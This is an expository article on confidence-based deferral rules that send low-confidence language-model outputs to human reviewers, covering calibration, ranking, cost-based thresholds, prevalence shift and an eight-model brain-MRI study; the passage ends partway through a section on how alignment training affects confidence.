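# Sending low-confidence cases to humans: deferral in clinical and other high-stakes uses of language models

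## What a confidence-based deferral rule is

A confidence-based deferral rule decides, case by case, whether an automated system acts on a model's answer or sends the case to a person. The system gives each answer a confidence score and compares it with a fixed threshold. It uses answers at or above the threshold without review and sends the remaining cases to a human reviewer. Researchers in pattern recognition have studied such rules for more than half a century under the name "reject option". Developers now apply them to large language models in finance, healthcare, law and other fields where a wrong answer is far worse than an extra review.

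Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, built a diagnostic system of this kind and tested it on old hospital records. One language model plays the physician and another plays the patient. The physician model asks questions, requests examination findings, blood tests and scan reports, and then gives a single diagnosis. The researchers ran every encounter five times and measured confidence by how closely the five diagnoses agreed in meaning.

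A deferral rule based on agreement between runs sends low-agreement cases to a clinician and leaves high-agreement cases to the model. One patient had the classic symptoms of early appendicitis but a normal CT scan, and the model reached the right diagnosis with reduced agreement. Another patient's record was labeled diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall, but the model consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the outside of the colon. The scoring counted this diagnosis as an error, although the radiology report supported it. The hospital's coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis, so the record carried a substitute.

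With the threshold at 0.90, the system kept 272 of 551 cases and got three of them wrong. It deferred the other 279, of which the model had diagnosed 49 incorrectly and 230 correctly.

### The terms and how to compute them

Deferral means handing a case to a human reviewer instead of acting on the model's answer. Abstention is a broader term and means that the model gives no answer, whether or not anyone else then takes the case. For example, a public chatbot that declines to answer a legal question abstains without deferring. An accepted case is one whose confidence clears the threshold, and a wrong answer on an accepted case is a high-confidence error.

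Two quantities describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between them, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, carried the same framework over to modern neural networks. Out of $n$ cases, let $A(\tau)$ be the number that the system accepts at threshold $\tau$, and let $W(\tau)$ be the number of those accepted cases in which the model's answer is wrong. Then

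$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A(\tau)}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{W(\tau)}{A(\tau)}.$$

In the diagnostic simulation, coverage was 272/551 (49.4%) and selective risk was 3/272 (1.1%). The model's error rate over all 551 cases was 9.4%. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold.

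Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

They had deferral partly in mind, since one of their examples is an automated diagnosis that should pass to human doctors when confidence is low. No finite set of cases can verify the definition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

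$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Ranking is a separate property. It concerns only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

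$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}\bigr).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The agreement score in the diagnostic simulation reached 0.860. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives an example of a model with perfect calibration but no ability to rank its answers. The model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time, so a threshold can only accept all of its answers or none.

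A developer can estimate a language model's confidence from the agreement between repeated runs, the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or the number it gives when asked how confident it is (its stated confidence). These measures can differ for the same answer, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another.

The reliability of the confidence signal also depends on the kind of model that produces it. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an aligned model, which behaves as an assistant, through post-training, which is further training on demonstrations, human preferences or rewards for answers that someone can check. Nearly every product uses an aligned model, and post-training tends to worsen the fairly good calibration that base models have on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports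 on nine major model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures, so anyone who wants to set a threshold has to measure calibration first.

### Setting the threshold from costs

C. K. Chow derived the best rule for trading errors against rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The reasoning takes a few lines. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, an error costs $C_E$ and a review costs $C_R$. Acting on the answer costs $(1-p)\,C_E$ on average. Deferring costs $C_R$ every time. The system should therefore accept the answer when

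$$(1-p)\,C_E \le C_R, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. The calculation either treats the reviewer's verdict as correct or counts the reviewer's mistakes as part of the cost of review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if review costs a fifth as much as an error, the decision depends only on whether $p$ exceeds 0.8. The exact value of $p$ is unnecessary, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

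Errors are rarely all equally harmful. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) set out the general version of the rule, which compares the expected loss from an answer with the loss assigned to review. Suppose review has a loss of 10, a missed heart attack 1,000 and a false alarm 50. If a model is 92% sure there is no heart attack, that answer has an expected loss of 80, so the case goes to a doctor. If it is 92% sure there is one, the expected loss is 4, so the system can raise the alarm without review.

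*Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification* describes a prototype that sorts child-welfare reports using thresholds that follow this logic. The component that reads incoming reports needs a confidence of 0.60 on low-risk cases and 0.90 on critical ones. Under Chow's formula, these thresholds treat a review as 40% as bad as an error on low-risk cases and 10% as bad on critical ones. The thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has validated them for real use.

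Often nobody can specify the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of the cost of a self-driving car handing control back to the driver. An organisation that knows what selective risk it will tolerate can fix that risk and accept as many cases as it allows. If it instead knows how many reviews its staff can handle, that number fixes coverage, and it can aim for the lowest selective risk at that coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which orders cases by expected loss and defers those above a threshold.

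All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. If a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too many answers from the first class and too few from the second, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and got higher accuracy at equal rejection rates on optical and radar images of farmland. They tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy, so the reported gain is probably overstated.

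An invented example shows how overconfidence lets errors through. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, Chow's threshold is $1 - 10/100 = 0.90$. Of 1,000 cases, 600 meet this threshold and skip review. If the model were calibrated, each of those answers would have at most a 10% chance of being wrong, so at most about 60 errors would get through. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* for a threshold of 0.8, which keeps a calibrated model's error rate below 0.2. But if the model is overconfident and only 80% of the 600 answers are right, 120 errors get through without review.

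| Policy (invented figures, faultless reviewers) | Errors that pass | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 cases | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold 0.90, calibrated model | at most 60 | 400 | at most 10,000 |
| Threshold 0.90, overconfident model | 120 | 400 | 16,000 |

With the overconfident model, the deferral rule leads to a higher expected loss than having no model. Each accepted case carries an expected loss of 20, twice the loss assigned to the review it avoided. This might not be obvious from the ECE. If the 600 accepted answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and the other 400 are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$. This figure is moderate because it averages the large gap above the threshold with no gap below it.

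At the same invented prices, deferral in the diagnostic simulation cost 3,090 (three errors and 279 reviews), compared with 5,200 for acting on every diagnosis and 5,510 for reviewing every case. The agreement score was not a calibrated probability (diagnoses at 0.90 or above were right 98.9% of the time), but it ranked the cases well enough for a threshold to lower the total cost.

### Two designs

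The design described so far is autonomous: the system acts alone on accepted cases, and people see only the cases the rule sends them. This design is meant to save labour, and its selective risk is the error rate of the final decisions on accepted cases.

In the advisory design, a human decides every case, and the rule controls only whether the model's advice appears. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this design with 259 clinicians who diagnosed patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, a model scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When a score was likely to mislead, the screen showed "the model defers to you" instead.

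A variant of the rule shows all of the model's output and marks the doubtful parts. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* describes software that drafts ultrasound reports from a physician's dictation. The physician checks every report, and the software highlights measurements, locations and findings whose word probabilities fall below a threshold.

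In the autonomous design, a high-confidence error takes effect without human review, whereas in the advisory design a clinician reviews the case with the model's wrong score on the screen. Because people still make every decision in the advisory design, its benefit has to come mainly from better decisions. Selective risk in that design measures only the quality of the advice shown. The patient's outcome depends on how the clinician uses that advice, which the formulas in this section don't cover.

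### The argument for deferral

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study of confidence in medical models that read images and text, observes that deferral relocates error and does not remove it. The case for deferral is that the new location is better, because a person there can catch the error. That argument has four premises:

1. Confidence separates right from wrong answers on the cases met in use.
2. A threshold set on past cases keeps errors within tolerance on future ones.
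3. The reviewer does better than the model on deferred cases.
4. Reviewers judge as well inside the system as they would without it.

If confidence does not separate right from wrong answers, the threshold picks cases more or less at random. Accepted answers are then wrong about as often as all answers, and reviewers get an arbitrary sample. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, found nearly this pattern in eight models that judged whether a brain scan showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On scans from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no threshold on stated confidence brought any model's error rate on accepted answers down to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold knowing which answers were right. With 10% errors allowed, they could accept one model's answers on 24.4% of the scans and each of the other models' answers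 on at most 2.5%. The reference labels came from tumour outlines rather than a radiologist's reading of each image, so some of the errors may be debatable. But four of the models failed the 5% target again on a subset limited to large lesions and to clean images far from any lesion.

Results on other clinical tasks are mixed. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports on a language model that predicted a dangerous loss of blood supply after a brain haemorrhage. Its mean confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. Predictions at 75 or above were wrong less often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still wrong. Lechuga López and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, even found models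 for intensive-care data that were uncertain when right and certain when wrong, especially on rarer conditions. Deferring the uncertain cases then discarded correct answers and kept wrong ones, and performance fell despite the models' strong scores on standard tests.

Even if confidence ranks cases well in the clinic where the developer tested it, the threshold may admit too many errors elsewhere. Nobody would notice these errors at once, because nobody reviews accepted cases. Zhang and colleagues found that their 0.90 threshold let through seven errors with three runs per case, three with five runs and one with ten. Replacing the software that compared the diagnoses raised coverage at a threshold of 0.85 from 62.6% to 73.9%, without a matching gain in accuracy. They concluded that each installation needs its own threshold.

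A change in the patient population can harm a deferral rule more than a change in software. In the brain-scan study, 17% of one model's "tumour" answers were wrong when 70% of the scans were abnormal. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated that 81% would be wrong if only 10% of the scans were abnormal, even if the model were just as good at telling normal scans from abnormal ones. Statistical methods can provably limit the error rate of accepted cases, but in their basic form they assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones.

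Deferral improves accuracy only if the reviewer does better than the model on the deferred cases specifically. If they do equally well, the review is wasted effort, and a worse reviewer adds errors. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the system deferred 279 cases, of which the model had already diagnosed 230 (82%) correctly. A clinician who diagnosed 80% of those 279 cases correctly would do worse than the model alone. No clinician reviewed the deferred cases, so the simulation doesn't show whether clinicians would have done better.

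Simulations tend to fill this gap with an assumption. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* modelled 1,000 predictions. The system accepted 765, of which 18.4% were wrong, and deferred 235, of which 34.5% were wrong. If reviewers correct 80% of the errors they receive, as the paper assumes, total errors fall from 222 to about 157, compared with 180 if the system had deferred 235 cases at random. About 141 of the remaining errors are in accepted cases, which reviewers don't see. The paper also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct prediction. If they overturned one in ten of the 154 correct predictions among the deferred cases, they would add about 15 errors.

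Evidence that people outperform a model usually comes from people working without it, and developers combine the two sets of results without testing people and model together. This relies on the fourth premise, that reviewers judge deferred cases as well as they would without the model. The premise fails if reviewers follow wrong advice (automation bias) or treat the deferral as a hint about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who knew that the model had withheld its score with clinicians who had no model. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 64% with the deferral message and 66% with no model. But the clinicians who saw the message missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments, a shift towards underdiagnosis and undertreatment that is not visible in the accuracy figures.

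## Calibration and ranking: which one deferral needs

The case for deferral assumes that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This is a claim about ranking, but most research on language models' confidence reports calibration instead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes calibration as the primary criterion in that literature and argues that it is not enough on its own.

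The two invented scores below describe the same five answers, three of them right.

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.37 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Most it can accept without error** | | nothing | 60% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right. But it gives all five answers the same confidence, so a threshold can only accept all of them or none. Its AUROC is 0.5 because a tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half a win, as in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026). Score B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.60, yet a threshold of 0.97 accepts every right answer and defers both wrong ones.

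A perfectly calibrated score ranks answers no better than chance only if it is constant. If it took two values, say 0.5 and 0.7, the answers scored 0.7 would be right more often, so the score would rank better than chance. It could still vary too little to be of much use in choosing which cases to defer.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines both properties in one number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into parts in 1973:

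$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{base-rate term}.$$

Reliability is zero under perfect calibration. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between confidence levels. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy. The Brier score is $0 - 0 + 0.24 = 0.24$ for score A and $0.365 - 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.365$ for score B. Lower is better, so score A gets the better result even though it cannot rank cases.

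Similar mismatches occur in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Consensus between a model's answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, although the signals covered partly different questions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators. Among the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (0.127) but the second-worst area under the risk-coverage curve, while Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE (0.168) and the best area. Part of the difference comes from OLMo's lower accuracy, which raises its whole curve, but a buyer who compared ECE alone would still have chosen OLMo over Gemma, the better moderator.

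When a model's confidence signal ranks answers poorly, reducing errors means discarding many valid answers, even if the signal is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a well-calibrated signal has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

### What rescaling cannot change

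Developers usually repair calibration by rescaling, which replaces each confidence $c$ with a new value $g(c)$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, cases keep the same order, so rescaling does not change the best trade-off between coverage and selective risk that a threshold can achieve. More exactly, let $C_\alpha$ be the largest coverage that any threshold reaches with a selective risk of at most $\alpha$, or zero if no threshold does. Rescaling leaves $C_\alpha$ unchanged for every $\alpha$.

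For any threshold $\tau$ on the old scores, $c_i \ge \tau$ exactly when $g(c_i) \ge g(\tau)$, because $g$ is strictly increasing. The threshold $g(\tau)$ on the new scores therefore accepts the same cases.

Any threshold on the new scores that accepts at least one case accepts exactly the cases that some threshold on the old scores would accept. That old threshold is $c^*$, the lowest old confidence among the accepted cases. Every case with an old confidence of $c^*$ or more has a new score of at least $g(c^*)$, so the new threshold accepts it.

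The system can therefore accept the same groups of cases with either set of scores. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which cases the system accepts, so rescaling doesn't change $C_\alpha$ for any $\alpha$. It doesn't change AUROC either, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Temperature scaling, the most common fix for poor calibration, divides the model's raw score for each option by a number $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities. With two options, the top option's probability is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the raw scores. This probability rises with $\Delta$ at every $T$, so the proof applies. In Hu's two-option moderation task, temperature scaling cut the ECE of six models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of their answers by confidence.

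With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two cases whose raw scores are $(-2, -3, -3)$ and $(0, -0.1, -3)$. At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to matter little, and in their image-classification tests temperature scaling improved calibration but barely improved selection. However, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 15 lowered the average AUROC of multi-class networks from 0.841 to 0.789.

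Better ranking generally takes new information about each case. Rabanser and Papernot got their largest gains by averaging five separately trained networks. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained small reasoning models directly on the quality of their answer probabilities. At a 20% error rate, the best threshold accepted 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points more of the multiple-choice questions for these models than for models given standard reward training, even after both were temperature-scaled.

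### Ties

Rescaling also cannot separate answers with equal confidence, and language models often output the same few confidence values. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, prompted nine models for their confidence on three yes/no benchmarks, one of them biomedical. Each model produced between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels per benchmark, with a median of 6 across all pairings of model and benchmark. In the median pairing, 58% of the cases shared a single level. If another 20% of cases lie above that level, an operator can accept 20% or 78% of the cases, but no share in between. Breaking the tie at random would allow intermediate coverage, but the added cases would have the same expected error rate as the whole tied group.

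*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how having few distinct confidence values limits the choice of threshold. On film reviews, the model used only eight values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but to reach 98% an operator had to reject 39.7%, because no threshold lay between the two. Some evaluations hide these jumps by drawing straight lines between the available points. Agreement between four sampled answers ranked first among five confidence measures when the points were joined by straight lines, but last when they were joined by steps that reflected the available thresholds.

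Asking for more digits does not help. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimals, ranking got worse in all six pairings they tried.

### When calibration still matters

The invariance result assumes that someone can choose the threshold by checking which answers were right. Calibration matters when the threshold is set another way.

The threshold is often a round number such as 0.9. With score B from the table above, a threshold of 0.9 accepts all five answers, including both errors. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this threshold on three commercial interfaces that return a probability for each option. They used 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna cleared the threshold on 59% of the English requests and 27% of the Javanese ones. Even among requests that an interface classified correctly in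 both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

In a smaller exploratory sample, the threshold that held observed errors to 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language only partly solves this problem. When the researchers fitted each language's threshold to the same 5% error rate, English coverage still exceeded the average of the other languages by 17.3 to 18.9 points. For gpt-6-luna, ECE did not reveal the problem, since no language's ECE differed detectably from that of English.

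Chow's cost formula likewise needs real probabilities. At the earlier prices of 100 for an error and 10 for a review, it sets the threshold at 0.90. Score A then defers all five answers, at a cost of 50, while score B accepts all five, at a cost of 200. Raising score B's threshold to 0.97 cuts its cost to 20. Good ranking therefore reduces cost more than good calibration here, but only if the operator has enough labelled cases to find the right threshold.

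Some tests of language models build the same trade-off into their scoring. With a threshold of 0.9, *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus nine for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a similar rule creates an incentive to abstain when the chance of success is low, but does not ensure that the model can estimate that chance.

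If clinicians correctly diagnose 85% of a certain kind of case, the system should keep only those the model has a more than 85% chance of getting right. A ranking orders the cases but doesn't show where the model's chance of being right falls below 85%. An overconfident model that states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time would keep cases that clinicians handle better.

Calibrated scores also let an operator estimate the error rate on accepted cases without labels, by averaging $1-c$ over those cases. For score B, which is miscalibrated, this estimate is 3% at a threshold of 0.9, but the true error rate is 40%.

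Recalibration is worthwhile for all these purposes. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested it on models that answer questions about medical images. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to observed accuracy, consistently reduced calibration error more than changing the prompt did. By the proof above, a rising curve like this cannot increase the share of cases that a well-chosen threshold could accept.

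### Eight models on brain scans

The November 2026 brain-scan study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tests ranking directly. Eight openly available vision-language models assessed 3,888 single MRI slices and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Of these slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. Expert outlines showed a lesion in 70% of the patients' slices.

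The researchers tried each of a model's confidence values as a threshold and recorded the largest share of slices it could accept within an error budget. No model met a 5% budget on the patients' slices. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B could accept 24.4% of them. The table shows how well each model found lesions and the share of slices it could accept at 20%. The last column shows the share accepted without using confidence, by taking all "yes" answers, all "no" answers or all answers, whichever is the largest group within the budget.

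| Model | Lesions found | Lesion-free patient slices called clear | Healthy volunteers' slices called clear | Coverage at 20% errors, by confidence | Coverage at 20% errors, by answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.3% | 61.5% | 95.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.8% | 87.2% | 70.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2% | 98.4% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.9% | 47.3% | 27.4% | 0 | 0 |
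| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 81.4% | 72.7% | 0 | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6% | 70.2% | 52.5% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.7% | 57.3% | 62.6% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0% | 60.1% | 69.0% | 57.8% | 0 |

For two models, ignoring confidence worked better than using it. MedGemma-4B's "yes" answers were wrong about 16% of the time, so accepting all of them met the 20% error budget. A confidence threshold accepts the most confident answers first, and the model apparently gave its less reliable "no" answers with more confidence. Using confidence worked better for Qwen3.6-27B. Its "yes" answers as a group narrowly missed the budget, but a confidence threshold removed enough errors to meet it while keeping 57.8% of the slices.

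Stated confidence also barely reflected how much harder small lesions were to find. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice the share of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its mean confidence was 0.96 for the largest and 0.95 for the smallest.

ECE would have predicted these results poorly. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, had earlier audited six of the eight models on five questions about brain scans. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best ECE, 0.272, while Gemma-4-12B had an ECE of 0.307 and the highest confidence on wrong answers. Yet on the tumour question, Gemma-4-12B offered far more usable coverage than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

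The failure at 5% is strong evidence because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the outcomes, which gives a model its best chance. For the same reason, the positive figures are optimistic, and a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse. The researchers also used the same threshold for "yes" and "no" answers, so separate thresholds might still identify a small reliable set.

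The models were small by current standards (3 to 27 billion parameters), and each was given a single slice, whereas a radiologist would see the whole scan. The results at looser budgets also depend on the labels. On the subset with only large lesions and clearly lesion-free slices, GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at the 20% budget rose from 2.5% to 56%.

The result doesn't carry over to every medical image model either. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model trained to score each candidate answer to a question about an image. Its accuracy was 62.3% on all test cases and 92.7% on the most confident 14.4%. Confidence clearly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, although the error rate in the most confident group was still above 5%.

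### How the link between confidence and correctness changes sign

Gemma-4-12B's more confident answers were more often right for the patients but more often wrong for the healthy volunteers, where the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. The correlation changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, although for two of them it was close to zero. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the covariance, an unscaled measure of how confidence and correctness move together.

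Let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean confidence of "yes" and "no" answers. Let PPV be the share of "yes" answers that are right and NPV the share of "no" answers that are right.

The overall mean confidence is $q\mu_1 + (1-q)\mu_0$. The "yes" answers lie $(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ above this mean, and the "no" answers lie $q(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ below it. Accuracy works the same way: "yes" answers lie $(1-q)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV})$ above the overall accuracy and "no" answers $q(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV})$ below it. Multiplying the two deviations for each answer and weighting by the answer's share gives a factor of $q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q)$. Adding the covariance that remains among answers of the same kind gives the full result, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

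$$\begin{aligned}\text{Cov}(c,z) ={}& q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV})\\ &+ q\,\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{yes}) + (1-q)\,\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{no}).\end{aligned}$$

The first line, the answer term, is positive if the answer the model states more confidently is also the more reliable one in that population. The second line measures whether, among answers of the same kind, the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

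Gemma-4-12B had almost nothing on the second line. Its mean confidence was 0.969 on correct "yes" answers and 0.970 on false alarms, and it was 0.905 on "no" answers whether they were right or wrong. The answer term therefore decides the sign:

| Gemma-4-12B | Glioma patients | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers ($q$) | 0.519 | 0.475 |
| "Yes" answers that are right (PPV) | 0.826 | 0 |
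| "No" answers that are right (NPV) | 0.443 | 1 |
| Confidence gap ($\mu_1-\mu_0$) | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Answer term | +0.006 | −0.016 |

The model was about 0.065 more confident when it said "yes". This helped among patients, whose lesions made "yes" more likely to be correct, and hurt among volunteers, for whom every "yes" was wrong. The confidence means pool both populations, so the signs in the table are more reliable than the exact sizes. The explanation fits three of the four models for which such means were available. For InternVL2.5-8B, a small difference in confidence within answers had the opposite effect.

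The volunteers' results also show why a test on healthy people can favour the wrong model. If nobody has a tumour, the error rate is the share of "yes" answers, so a program that always answers "no" gets a perfect score. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% budget on volunteers without deferring any slices, but it found only 42.3% of the patients' lesions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% budget, also without deferring any, and found 4.2% of the lesions.

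### When the disease becomes rarer

Patients and volunteers differed in more than health. The volunteers' images still showed the skull, for example, which processing had removed from the patients' images. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices while holding constant how well each model recognized lesions and lesion-free slices. For Gemma-4-12B, Bayes' rule gives these error rates:

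| Share of slices with a lesion | "Yes" answers that are wrong | "No" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 35% |
| 10% | 81% | 6% |

When "yes" is the correct answer in 70% of cases, a high confidence threshold mostly keeps the model's better answers. At 10%, it mostly keeps the worse ones, because the model is still more confident when it answers "yes". A hospital that validated the threshold in a tumour clinic and then used it for routine scans could therefore accept the wrong answers and send the right ones to its radiologists. This follows from reweighting the cases; the researchers did not test a threshold from one clinic in another.

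A calibrated probability can be corrected for such a change. If the share of cases with the disease moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and the disease looks the same in both places, then

$$\text{new odds of disease} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Going from 70% to 10% divides the odds of "yes" by 21. A "yes" at 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to about 0.9 to 1, a probability of 0.475. A "no" at 0.60 rises to 0.97. The correction lowers confidence in "yes" answers and raises it in "no" answers, so it changes their order, which no single increasing rescaling can do.

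Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction with conventional image classifiers on 30 medical tasks. Calibration got worse as the mix of diagnoses moved away from that in the development data, and temperature scaling did not fix it. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer to the new mix either. Adding an offset for each diagnosis, fitted to the expected local frequencies, kept calibration error near zero even when one diagnosis was ten times as common as another. The method requires an estimate of those frequencies but no newly labelled images. Only one of 53 earlier papers using the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

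## How alignment training changes a model's confidence

Post-training usually worsens a base model's calibration by making it overconfident. OpenAI described this effect in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) noted that post-training reduces false statements but worsens calibration. If post-training only inflated confidence scores, an operator could correct for it by raising the threshold below which cases go to a human. Post-training harms deferral more if it also changes how answers rank by confidence.

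### Why next-word training gives calibrated probabilities

A base model learns by predicting each next word in a large body of text. Its loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose that many passages look alike to the model and that the same word follows in 70% of them. If the model gives that word probability $q$, its average loss is

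$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where its slope, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero. The loss is 0.61 there and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, so training penalizes overconfidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that miscalibration is therefore small after this stage. A calibrated model can still make errors. Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Such errors do little harm in a deferral system as long as the model gives them low probability.

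The argument applies to word probabilities, not to the confidence a model states when asked. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B for its confidence on questions that require combining several facts. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.54, the latter close to chance.

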